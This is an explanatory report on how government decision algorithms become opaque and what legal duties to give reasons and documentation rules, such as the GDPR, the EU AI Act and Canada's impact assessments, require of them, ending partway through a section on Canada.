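# Opaque and transparent algorithms in government: can design requirements make automated decisions explainable?

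## What makes a government algorithm opaque, and what would make it transparent?

Governments use algorithms to decide, or to help officials decide, whether a family receives benefits, which visa applications get a closer look, and which welfare claims investigators reopen. *Understanding algorithms* (2021), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit, defines an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions by which a computer combines and analyzes large amounts of data. The court's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) reports that algorithms make millions of decisions automatically every month, and that the government could not carry out its policies without them.

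A government algorithm is opaque when the people it affects cannot find out how it works, or cannot understand it when shown. The usual response is to demand transparency, though *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that there is little agreement on what algorithmic transparency means. Transparency also depends on the audience. A system is transparent to those who have access to information about it, but a file that satisfies an auditor may be useless to a benefits claimant.

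### Written rules and learned models

In a rule-based system, people write the conditions in advance and the computer applies them. Several US states work out eligibility for public benefits this way, on platforms such as Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) report in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that when these platforms failed, the cause was typically incorrectly coded rules or code that distorted the policy behind it.

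In a learned model, the computer derives the rule from past cases through machine learning, rather than a person writing it. The computer finds the combination of facts that best predicts the known outcomes of many old files, then applies that combination to new files. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used such a model to score welfare recipients for fraud risk. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analyzed the model, small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands for recipients the system had flagged.

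Decisions also differ in how much officials take part. In an automated decision, software settles a person's case without meaningful human involvement. Caseworkers on the state benefits platforms often review only a sample of results before these become final, so claimants outside the sample get decisions that no official has looked at.

In decision support, an official makes the decision, taking the software's output into account. One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. When somebody reports suspected child abuse or neglect, the tool computes a risk score from county records, and a call screener uses the score to help decide whether to open an investigation. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page says the tool is designed to "support, not replace, professional judgment."

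The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the methodology report for the tool's second version, describes a "high-risk protocol" under which the default is to investigate any referral that scores above 17 out of 20 and involves a child of 16 or younger. A supervisor who disagrees must justify the override in writing. About 24% of referrals fall into this category, and for those families the supervisor decides whether to depart from a default the software has already selected. Some lawyers avoid drawing this line by using a wider term. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, counts both as "automated decision-making," including even a computerized decision tree that guides an official through the stages of a case.

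### From a list of conditions to a language model

Rystrøm and colleagues sort government systems into five classes, roughly by how far a person can inspect them. The first class is hand-coded rules. A benefits system may contain thousands of intersecting rules, which can be too many for a person to follow, but a person can still read each one.

The next group is learned models that an expert can still inspect, and the Allegheny tool is the standard example. Its first version, in use until November 2018, was a logistic regression. This method multiplies each fact about a case by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total z, and turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The computer chooses the weights that best fit past cases. Anyone who has the weights can see which facts raise or lower the probability, and how strongly.

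The second version uses a related method called LASSO regression, which drops less useful variables by setting their weights to zero. It kept 126 of the 451 candidate variables. This version came into full use on October 27, 2019, according to a later evaluation by Allegheny County (2024). The model estimates the probability that a child will enter out-of-home care within two years, and a score of 20 means that this probability is among the highest 5%.

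The county has published the list of the model's variables and supplies the weights on request. The variables include a child's earlier referrals, a parent's months in the county jail, the mother's smoking before pregnancy, and whether the report came in during the morning. The weights take some care to interpret. A parent's jail record enters the model through four overlapping variables (months and share of months, over one year and over three), so no single weight gives the record's effect.

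The builders also tried models that are much harder to read. One was a random forest, which combines the results of 500 decision trees, each a branching series of questions. Another, XGBoost, linked 1,000 trees in sequence. The team compared models by the chance that each would rank a randomly chosen child who later entered care above one who did not. LASSO scored 76.0%, the random forest 76.3% and XGBoost 75.8%, differences well within the margin of error, while plain logistic regression scored only 64.0%. The team was cautious about the tree models partly because they are difficult to debug once they are running.

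Rystrøm and colleagues classify random forests as black boxes, along with neural networks, which governments use for tasks such as face recognition. A neural network passes its inputs through many successive layers of weighted sums, so an individual weight doesn't correspond to any fact about the case. To learn how the network behaves, experts have to test it from outside or rely on approximate explanations that a second method produces afterwards.

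A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. This general training lets it answer questions, summarize files or draft letters on instruction, though it was not built for any one of those tasks. The agency usually gets the model from an outside company, so it depends on training data and design choices that its staff cannot fully inspect. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on models of this kind, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The last class is agents, which carry out sequences of actions across other software and are now mostly built on language models. Estonia is rebuilding its public-service chatbot, Bürokratt, to work more like an agent.

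### Where opacity comes from

A system's place on this range only partly determines how opaque it is. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), which lawyers and public-administration scholars still build on, traces opacity to deliberate secrecy, readers' lack of technical skill, and complexity that even experts can't follow. Government systems can also be opaque because nobody recorded why they were built as they were, a source Burrell doesn't list.

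Even simple software can be kept secret. Spain's BOSCO, which checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, applies written rules, but the government long refused to release its code. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish between people not knowing that a system exists and knowing only that it exists. Neither form of secrecy has much to do with technology, since an office can also keep a paper checklist secret. Applicants have the least access to information about a system, though officials may have no more if a vendor holds the model. Auditors with a legal right of access have the least trouble. Judges can order disclosure, but English courts reviewing government decisions ordinarily rely instead on the authority's "duty of candour," its obligation to give the court a full account of the relevant facts. Lord Sales expects that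 claimants may need the code itself, and that courts may then have to restrict who can read it.

Lack of skill remains a barrier even when source code is disclosed. Most applicants, officials and judges lack the programming training needed to read it, and Selbst and Barocas add that even this training may not be enough. A court can hear experts, but judicial review in England usually proceeds on the papers, without expert evidence, and Lord Sales warns that calling and cross-examining specialists will be slow and expensive. This is probably the easiest barrier for an institution to remove, because an audit office can hire a programmer, though a person appealing a benefits refusal usually cannot.

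Complexity stops everyone, the builders included. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection." They name four properties that decide how soon a reader gets lost:

- linearity, where equal changes in an input always produce equal changes in the output;
- monotonicity, where raising an input always moves the output in the same direction;
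- continuity, where small changes in an input do not cause sudden jumps;
- dimensionality, the number of variables.

Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person can run the model in their head. The Allegheny model does well on direction by that test but badly on dimensionality, because nobody can hold 126 variables in mind. A patient person with the weights, the family's data and a calculator could still reproduce the result. The arithmetic is also possible in principle for a large neural network, but a person would learn almost nothing from following it.

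Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutability from a problem that people often confuse with it, in which a relationship may be visible but still make no sense to the person looking at it. With the morning-call variable, anyone can see that the model uses the time of the report, but the variable list does not explain why the hour should bear on a child's risk. Perhaps different kinds of people phone at different times of day, but one cannot tell from the weights. Selbst and Barocas argue that understanding why a model has the rules it does requires looking at how people developed it, including the options they considered and dropped.

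A government algorithm can be opaque because the responsible authority lacks records about it. For one algorithm in its 2021 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the responsible minister had no information on the algorithm's quality, or on the documents meant to show that it met the relevant standards, and referred the auditors to the supplier. Auditors notice missing records first because they ask for the file. The gap also affects judges who must decide whether an authority used its power for a proper purpose, and officials who inherited the system from colleagues who have since left. An applicant may never learn that the record is missing. Unlike complexity, missing records are not a technical problem, and they can affect a ten-line eligibility rule as badly as a neural network.

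### Code, documentation and explanation

Transparency can mean access to the code, documentation of the whole system, or an explanation of one case. Access to the code lets a reader inspect or run the software. Documentation records what the system is for, what data went into it, what choices its developers made, how they tested it and how officials use it. An explanation of a case shows one person how the system produced a particular output. Each helps with some sources of opacity much more than others.

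| Source of opacity | Access to code | Documentation of the system | Explanation of one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate secrecy | Removes it, for readers with the skill | Reveals purpose, data and tests, though perhaps not the exact rule | Reveals the factors in that case only |
| Lack of technical skill | No help | Helps, if the text is in plain language | Helps the person concerned |
| Complexity | Little help; allows outside testing | Shows how well the system performs, not how it reaches an output | Often only an approximation |
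| No record of design choices | Shows what the makers built, not why | Helps, if they wrote it at the time | No help |

Publishing an algorithm's code may not be enough to explain its decisions. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which could disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave. If the agency published that line of code, a mother who had been refused and could read code would learn the threshold. She still wouldn't know how many months of unemployment the agency's database held for her, or whether someone had decided to count leave as unemployment. To find out, she would need to see her record and the definition of unemployment used, which may not appear in the program.

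Published code can contain even less when the model is learned from data. The training program is generic, and the rule it produces is in the fitted weights, which are usually stored in a separate file. Lighthouse Reports needed formal and informal records requests and months of negotiation to obtain Rotterdam's model itself. With it, the journalists could run experiments and show which groups the system tended to place under suspicion. Their work added to public knowledge, but it required time and technical training, and a recipient with a letter from the city could not have done it alone.

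*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes that where nobody can explain a model's individual outputs, authorities should instead publish stable principles that state what the model is meant to do and what it will not do. This documentation alone would not let an applicant tell whether the system had gone wrong in her case, so Abiri also proposes short letters of reasons for serious decisions and a way for people to contest the outcome.

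An agency can document a complex model well. The Allegheny methodology report gives the settings and test results for the random forest and XGBoost models as well as for the model the county adopted. In it, Vaithianathan and colleagues explain why they dropped public-benefits records (the data had changed over time) and why they abandoned a second model that predicted repeat referrals (high scores could reflect custody disputes). They also admit that they had overstated the first version's accuracy, because one sibling could be in the training data and another in the test data. An auditor could learn a good deal from this report, and could have learned nearly as much if the county had chosen the random forest. The call screener gets less information. For most referrals the screen shows a score on a bar running from green to red, and for a high-risk referral it shows a text label instead of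 the score.

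## What must a government explain about a decision?

Most legal systems require public authorities to give reasons for at least some of their decisions. In law, reasons are the facts, the legal rule and the considerations that an authority uses to justify its decision. The duty to give them still applies when a computer makes the decision.

Reasons help the person affected understand the decision and judge whether to appeal. If a letter tells an applicant that her income is 40 euros over the limit, she can check the figure. An appeal body also needs a stated ground that it can review. In *What's in the Box?*, a University of Copenhagen working paper, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) add that writing reasons can improve the decision, because the authority has to test the facts against the legal requirements more carefully.

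A government also owes people a justification for decisions that are correct and that nobody would contest, because it has so much power over them. A dissatisfied customer can go to another shop, but someone refused a disability benefit cannot apply to another government.

### How the duty differs between legal systems

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions, including the factual and legal considerations that determined them. Denmark's Public Administration Act imposes a general duty to give reasons. A written decision that goes even partly against a person must cite the legal rules, the main considerations behind any use of discretion and, where necessary, the facts that mattered most. The reasons must be truthful, and officials may use standard wording if they tie it to the case.

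English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them for specific decisions. For example, a council that decides a homeless applicant doesn't qualify for help must tell the applicant why. Judges have also required reasons where fairness calls for them. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to explain to prisoners serving life sentences how he had arrived at their minimum terms. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court upheld the quashing of a planning permission because the councillors had departed from their officers' advice without giving adequate reasons.

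In the United States, much of the duty comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which bars the government from taking away a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the government must tell welfare recipients why it plans to end their benefits, and give them a hearing, before it does so. The person who decides must then give the reasons for the decision and the evidence for them. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court held that the procedure required depends on the person's interest, the government's interest, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error. A claimant's right to an explanation therefore depends on what is at stake and how much the explanation would help to prevent mistakes.

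### Legal and causal explanations

These duties were developed for human officials, and lawyers disagree about what they require when software takes part. Olsen and colleagues examine the question using a Danish casework scenario. A parent who looks after a child with a "serious, chronic or long-term" illness at home can claim compensation from the municipality for lost earnings. In the scenario, the municipality refuses Parent A's application because the child's illness does not count as serious.

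In a legal explanation of this refusal, the municipality states which facts failed to meet which rule. It cites the provision, names the child's illness, and explains how that illness differs from those that qualify, perhaps by referring to a checklist of symptoms. Parent A can respond with a new medical report or argue that the municipality has misread the statute.

A causal explanation describes what happened inside the person or system that made the decision. For a caseworker, it would cover brain activity and the training and habits that shaped it. For a learned model, it would cover the weights and the arithmetic. Nobody expects a municipality to give such an account of a caseworker, and Olsen and colleagues argue that the law should not demand one of a model. Neither account would show Parent A how the facts and the statute lead to a refusal.

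They conclude that the standard the law already applies to human officials is enough. They support algorithmic transparency in general, but reject the claim that an authority may not use a system unless it is transparent. In their view, the duty to give reasons under current law is no stricter for software than for people.

They also propose an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, to check whether a system meets the human standard. As Slosser (2022) describes it in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, a caseworker and a computer each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official who doesn't know which draft is which then picks the more convincing one and finalizes the decision from it.

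Slosser acknowledges the approach's limits. It suits areas with many similar written cases, such as land use or certain benefits, and may not work for harder ones. It also assumes that the reasons people get today are good enough. According to Slosser, a typical refusal letter contains boilerplate about the rules, a vague statement that the applicant did not meet the criteria, and instructions for appealing. Treating such letters as the target could entrench authorities' reluctance to say more.

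A more basic difficulty is that a well-written legal explanation can be false. Suppose a model trained on old files gives Parent A's claim a low score because few claims from the same district succeeded in the past. A second program then drafts a refusal letter saying the illness isn't serious. The letter cites the right provision and the right diagnosis, and it might well beat a caseworker's draft in a blind comparison, because the senior official sees only the two texts. Parent A would then appeal against a ground that played no part in the refusal.

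Danish law requires truthful reasons, so it would not accept that letter. The standard for human decisions, properly applied, is therefore already partly about what caused the decision. The authority need not describe the model's arithmetic to Parent A, but someone has to find out which inputs affected the model's output before the authority can truthfully say why it refused.

The harm a false reason does depends on the decision. Where the rule allows only one right answer, such as an income limit, an appeal body can look at the facts and decide afresh, whatever caused the original error. But a word like "serious" leaves room for judgment. Courts tend to give authorities some latitude in applying it and ask instead whether they considered something irrelevant, which a false reason can hide.

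### The EU Court of Justice on automated decisions

A dispute in Austria over a mobile phone contract produced a real mismatch of this kind. The main law at issue was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which treats automated decisions separately from the ordinary duty to give reasons.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. A public authority would most naturally rely on the last exception. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved." Lawyers argued for years about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation.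 On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does.

The case began when a mobile operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from saying more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data about her had received "equal weighting."

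An Austrian federal court found in 2019 that this was not enough. Its decision became final, but the company provided nothing further, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act because it considered the duty fulfilled. CK then sued to have the decision enforced. The Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert, who said that the company should disclose:

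- the personal data it had used to build each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check Dun & Bradstreet's account. There was good reason to check it, because the score the company had given her indicated very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had led to her being turned down over 10 euros a month.

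The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. The CJEU answered that a person may demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, even if the calculation is complex. If the actual profiling differed from the account CK received, the company had to explain the difference.

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list of what the explanation should contain. The GDPR requires information that is concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Most people cannot understand a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, so neither is a sufficient explanation. The explanation exists mainly so that a person can put her point of view and contest the decision, and a formula would not help CK do either. The company had to show her which of her personal data it had used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025),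 a press release about the judgment, adds that she should understand how it had used them.

For profiling like this, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to give CK a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The company might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years rather than one. This would be easy to understand and would show her that her address history had counted, but it wouldn't tell her why the company thought address history was a good guide to whether people pay their phone bills. The CJEU left open how a company should work out such an explanation, which is a technical problem with some pitfalls.

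CK has a separate right to see the personal data and check them for errors. This can matter more than the explanation, since even a sound rule gives the wrong answer when someone has typed in the wrong date of birth.

If an organization believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, because the balancing has to happen case by case. This procedure also lets a body with legal powers compare the explanation with the system, which CK could not have done with an explanation alone, however clearly the company wrote it.

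The defendant was a private company, but Article 15 also binds public authorities that control personal data. But a state can restrict the right by legislation if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of people's rights. When a law authorizes the automated decision, that law also sets the safeguards. The GDPR specifies minimum rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome only for decisions based on contract or consent.

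The ruling requires an explanation that falls between the two kinds Olsen and colleagues distinguish. It must be in ordinary language, as they would want, but it must also describe what the system did, so a plausible legal justification written afterwards would not be enough. It is therefore hard to argue that software faces no special standard under current EU law, at least for automated decisions that use personal data.

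### Decisions that software only supports

Article 22 doesn't cover every decision that software influences, but the CJEU extended it somewhat in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to sign a contract. By the same reasoning, a public authority might not avoid Article 22 just by having an official approve the software's recommendation. If a European authority copied Allegheny County's protocol, under which a high score makes investigation the default, a court would have to decide whether the score or the supervisor had determined the outcome.

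Much decision support falls outside even this wider reading. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research program, gives the example of fraud detection, where an algorithm flags people as suspicious and human officials then investigate them. The ordinary duty to give reasons also leaves a gap. If an investigator finds undeclared income and stops a benefit, the letter will give the income as the reason. That reason may be true and lawful but still not explain why the authority searched this person's finances and not her neighbor's.

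The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the text of a person's right to an explanation from the organization that used an AI system to make a decision about them. The decision must be based on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, in areas that include public benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human makes the decision, which is its main advantage over the GDPR.

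Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first for automated decisions. The Act also exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. AlgoSoc warns that organizations may use these exemptions to avoid having to explain decisions. The danger is smaller for systems that profile individuals, because the Act always treats those as high-risk when they fall in a listed area.

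Article 86 may not cover rule-based systems, because the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules people wrote. A benefits program with thousands of hand-coded conditions may therefore fall outside the article, even if no claimant could work out why it refused her. The GDPR still applies if the program decides without an official. If an official signs off each case after a real review, the claimant may be able to rely only on the ordinary duty to give reasons.

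It is also unclear how much an organization has to say. An official could describe the system's role in one sentence ("a risk score was among the factors considered") and then present conventional reasons as the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the information must enable people to challenge a decision effectively, which one sentence about a risk score would hardly do.

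The right to an explanation seems to be in force already, but the rules that settle which systems are high-risk are not. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the right applies. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law published that July postponed the rules on classifying these high-risk systems, and the duties of the organizations that make and use them, until December 2, 2027. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter. An authority could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

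The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. The new Article 22C, in force since February 5, 2026, covers significant decisions that an organization makes about a person solely by automated processing, which means without meaningful human involvement. The organization must give the person information about the decision and enable them to give their views on it, have a human intervene, and contest the outcome.

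Article 22C thus provides no safeguards for a person whose case an official has meaningfully considered, even if a risk score was the deciding factor. The UK has no equivalent of Article 86, so that person has to rely on whatever duty to give reasons applies to the particular decision. There may be none, because English law has no general duty to give reasons. UK courts can take account of the CJEU's 2025 ruling, but they don't have to follow it.

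### Is it a double standard?

These laws require more explanation when software decides than when a person does, and some philosophers think this is a mistake. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human beings are. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about what caused their own choices and sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with those choices. A caseworker who refuses a claim at the end of a long day may not know that tiredness affected the decision.

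Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance," which means explaining behavior by what someone believes and wants rather than by how their brain works. People justify their actions to each other this way, and Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithmic decisions to work at a similar level. They see little use in describing a system's internal structure. That is a good objection to giving CK the formula, but the CJEU wouldn't do that either.

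Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), reply that a double standard is justified in some situations. For government decisions, one good reason is that people know a lot about other people. When a caseworker says that an illness isn't serious, the reader can guess at the possible reasons, including prejudice and haste. A learned model can use any pattern that happens to predict the outcome, such as the time of day someone phoned to report a concern about a child. So the same sentence in a letter is weaker evidence of how the decision was made when a model made it.

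Scale also matters, because a flaw in a model can affect every case in the country, while an unreasonable caseworker affects only the cases they handle. Colleagues who decide differently may also make the caseworker's unreasonable decisions visible, but no such comparison is available when one model handles every case consistently.

Some evidence can also be easier to get from a machine than from a person. An investigator with access to a model can run it again on the same file with one fact changed and see whether the result changes. Nobody can do that with a caseworker, who remembers the first file. Asking for this evidence assumes only that an authority should use an available check, not that people are transparent.

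Zerilli and colleagues are still right that if the rules for software become so demanding that authorities go back to slower and less accurate human decisions, some applicants will be worse off, even though a person gives them the reasons. The double-standard objection is therefore strong against a demand for complete technical transparency but weak against a demand that the stated reasons be the real ones, because the law also requires that of officials, even if it has often had to rely on their word.

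### Agency and legitimacy

So far the case for explanation has mostly been practical, since people need to know the grounds of a decision to contest it. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2024), Eden Sarid and Omri Ben-Zvi argue that giving people adequate reasons is also part of respecting their agency, meaning their capacity to understand reasons and act on them. An authority that decides on grounds people cannot understand fails to show this respect, even if the decision is correct. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry that citizens who get used to decisions nobody can explain may come to see government as a mysterious force and feel alienated from it.

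A lottery is a useful test of this view. Governments sometimes allocate visas or school places by chance, and the losers get no reason specific to them. Few people would say a fair lottery disrespects the losers' agency, but the losers know how they lost, and nobody has judged them. When a government uses a model to score a parent as a danger to her child, or a claimant as a likely cheat, it is judging that person. If nobody can explain the basis for the judgment, she cannot answer it or learn from it. The argument seems strongest for decisions of this kind, and much weaker for an algorithm that assigns appointment times.

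However, much existing administration would fail Sarid and Ben-Zvi's standard along with the software, since the vague human-written letter that Slosser describes does little for anyone's agency. A claimant might also reasonably prefer an accurate system whose decisions can't be explained to an official who writes thoughtful letters but is often wrong, because receiving the benefit she is entitled to supports her agency in practice. But if the system refuses her claim, she can't tell whether that is one of its few mistakes, and its overall accuracy doesn't help her argue an appeal.

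Even a faithful explanation does not always help a person to act. Someone who learns that a smaller debt would have changed the result can try to pay it down. But if she learns that the result would have been different had she been ten years younger, she cannot change her age, though she may now have grounds for a discrimination claim.

The argument from legitimacy concerns the authority's right to decide. A public body has only the powers that the law gives it, and Olsen and colleagues see reasons as a way of showing that it has stayed within them. Nobody can show that a decision has lawful grounds without knowing what those grounds are. An authority could give some of this assurance to people other than the claimant, which isn't true of respect for a person's agency. A court might examine the system in private, or auditors might test it on thousands of cases, without the claimant understanding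 any of it. Abiri's published principles would offer similar assurance. However, these measures would not establish whether the authority acted lawfully in refusing a particular claimant.

Whether people accept a decision as legitimate is a separate matter. Slosser suggests that a boilerplate explanation may satisfy someone who believes a fair-minded human wrote it, while the same words from a machine may not. If so, an authority could exploit that trust by having an official sign letters written by software, which might make the letters easier to accept without making the reasons in them any truer.

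## What do documentation requirements demand, and what have they produced?

To test whether an authority's stated reasons are its real ones, a court or an auditor needs records of what the software does and why its makers built it that way. Several governments now require such records. Their requirements differ in who writes the records, and even more in who can read them.

| Scheme | Who writes | What they write | Main readers | Position in early December 2026 |
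|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 11 to 13 | The system's maker | Technical file, logging function, instructions for use | Regulators; authorities that use the system | Does not apply yet |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The federal department that uses the system | Scored impact assessment; explanations of decisions | The public; people refused | Applies to systems built or bought since April 2020 |
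| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government bodies | A standard record for each tool | The public | Mandatory by government policy, not by statute |
| US inventories and high-impact rules | Federal agencies | Yearly list of AI uses; impact assessments | The public (list); agency managers (assessments) | In force; deadline for high-impact systems passed in April 2026 |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Federal agencies and many companies | A statement in the privacy policy | The public | Duty begins on December 10, 2026 |

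### The EU's technical file, logs and instructions

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. It assigns most of the paperwork to the "provider," meaning the organization that develops or commissions a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider is usually a software company, but a tax office that builds its own model is also a provider. The organization that uses the system is the "deployer."

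Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write a technical file before the system goes on the market or into service, and must keep the file up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page gives the minimum contents, which include:

- the system's general logic, what it optimizes for, and how its parameters matter;
- the key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them;
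- where the training data came from, and how the makers selected, labeled and cleaned them;
- test logs and reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible;
- accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom deployers will use the system;
- the changes the provider makes over the system's life.

This list directly addresses the problem of missing records. If the Allegheny tool fell under the Act, its file would have to include the builders' reasons for predicting entry into care rather than, say, injury, and probably also what they assumed when they included the hour of the phone call. People forget such things or leave, so the requirement to write the file before the system goes into use matters as much as the contents.

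However, the family whose call the tool scores would not see the file. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the file must demonstrate the system's compliance with the Act to national authorities and "notified bodies," which assess products before they reach the market. Article 11 doesn't require anyone to publish the file.

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation if they need it for their work. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act last July, they request it from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Small and medium-sized firms could already use a simplified version of the file, and the regulation extends this option to "small mid-caps," the next size up. How much an auditor can learn from a simplified file will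 depend on the form, which the Commission has to design.

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lives, so that providers and deployers can spot risks and monitor how the systems run. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the article lists what the log must contain, including the input data behind each match and the people who checked the result. It has no such list for a benefits model, so a log could show which version of the model scored a claim, and when, without preserving the data it used. The Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the log may no longer exist if a claimant appeals late or the case takes a year to reach a court.

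Article 13 comes closest of the three to requiring explainability. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, human oversight measures, and how to collect and read the logs. The instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output, but only "where applicable." A provider can therefore sell a model with no means of explaining individual outputs, as long as officials can still interpret and use them properly. The Act doesn't specify how much a caseworker must understand for a system to meet that standard.

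### Which EU duties apply today

These three articles do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the amending law, in force since July 27, postponed them and the other high-risk duties to December 2, 2027. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the date is August 2, 2028.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have even longer to comply, until August 2, 2030, if the system was in service before the new rules apply. A significant change to the design ends this grace period early. But a city that starts using a fraud model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could lawfully go almost three years without a technical file for it.

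The grace period also covers later copies of the same system because, under the law's recitals, the period depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. If one municipality installs a product before the deadline, the supplier can keep selling it unchanged to others.

Some parts of the Act now apply to governments, but they don't produce a record of how a benefits model works. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025. Authorities must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy," though under the 2026 law they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Since August 2026, people must generally be told when they are dealing with a chatbot.

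The amending law also slightly reduced what the public will be able to read. A provider that relies on the exemption for systems without significant risk must document its assessment and register the system in a public EU database. The original law required the entry to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, but the European Parliament and Council deleted that requirement. The database will show which exemption the provider relied on but not why the provider thinks it applies. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment.

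The official reason for the delay is that the standards and regulators needed to support the law weren't ready. Providers can show compliance by following harmonized standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Many member states were also late in setting up their regulators.

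In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has mainly given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments leave those demands in place.

The lack of a standard is a good reason to postpone certification, because a company needs to know what will count as a pass, but a weaker reason to postpone recording design choices. The Allegheny team recorded its rejected models and its own mistakes without a European standard to follow. An authority that waits until 2030 may find that the people who could explain its system have left.

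### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is already in force and covers systems that make or support decisions. Before a federal department starts using such a system, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and the department's duties increase with the level.

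For example, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a triage system to sort applications from abroad for temporary resident (visitor) visas by complexity. For some routine applications, the system also decides that the applicant is eligible, and an officer then checks for any other reason to refuse entry. The system never refuses anyone, and officers make the final decision on every application.

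Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined the assessment that IRCC published for this system. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, covering the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. Another 41 questions ask what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting outsiders or testing for bias. Most of the questions offer fixed answers, often yes or no, and only nine of the risk questions ask for a long written explanation.

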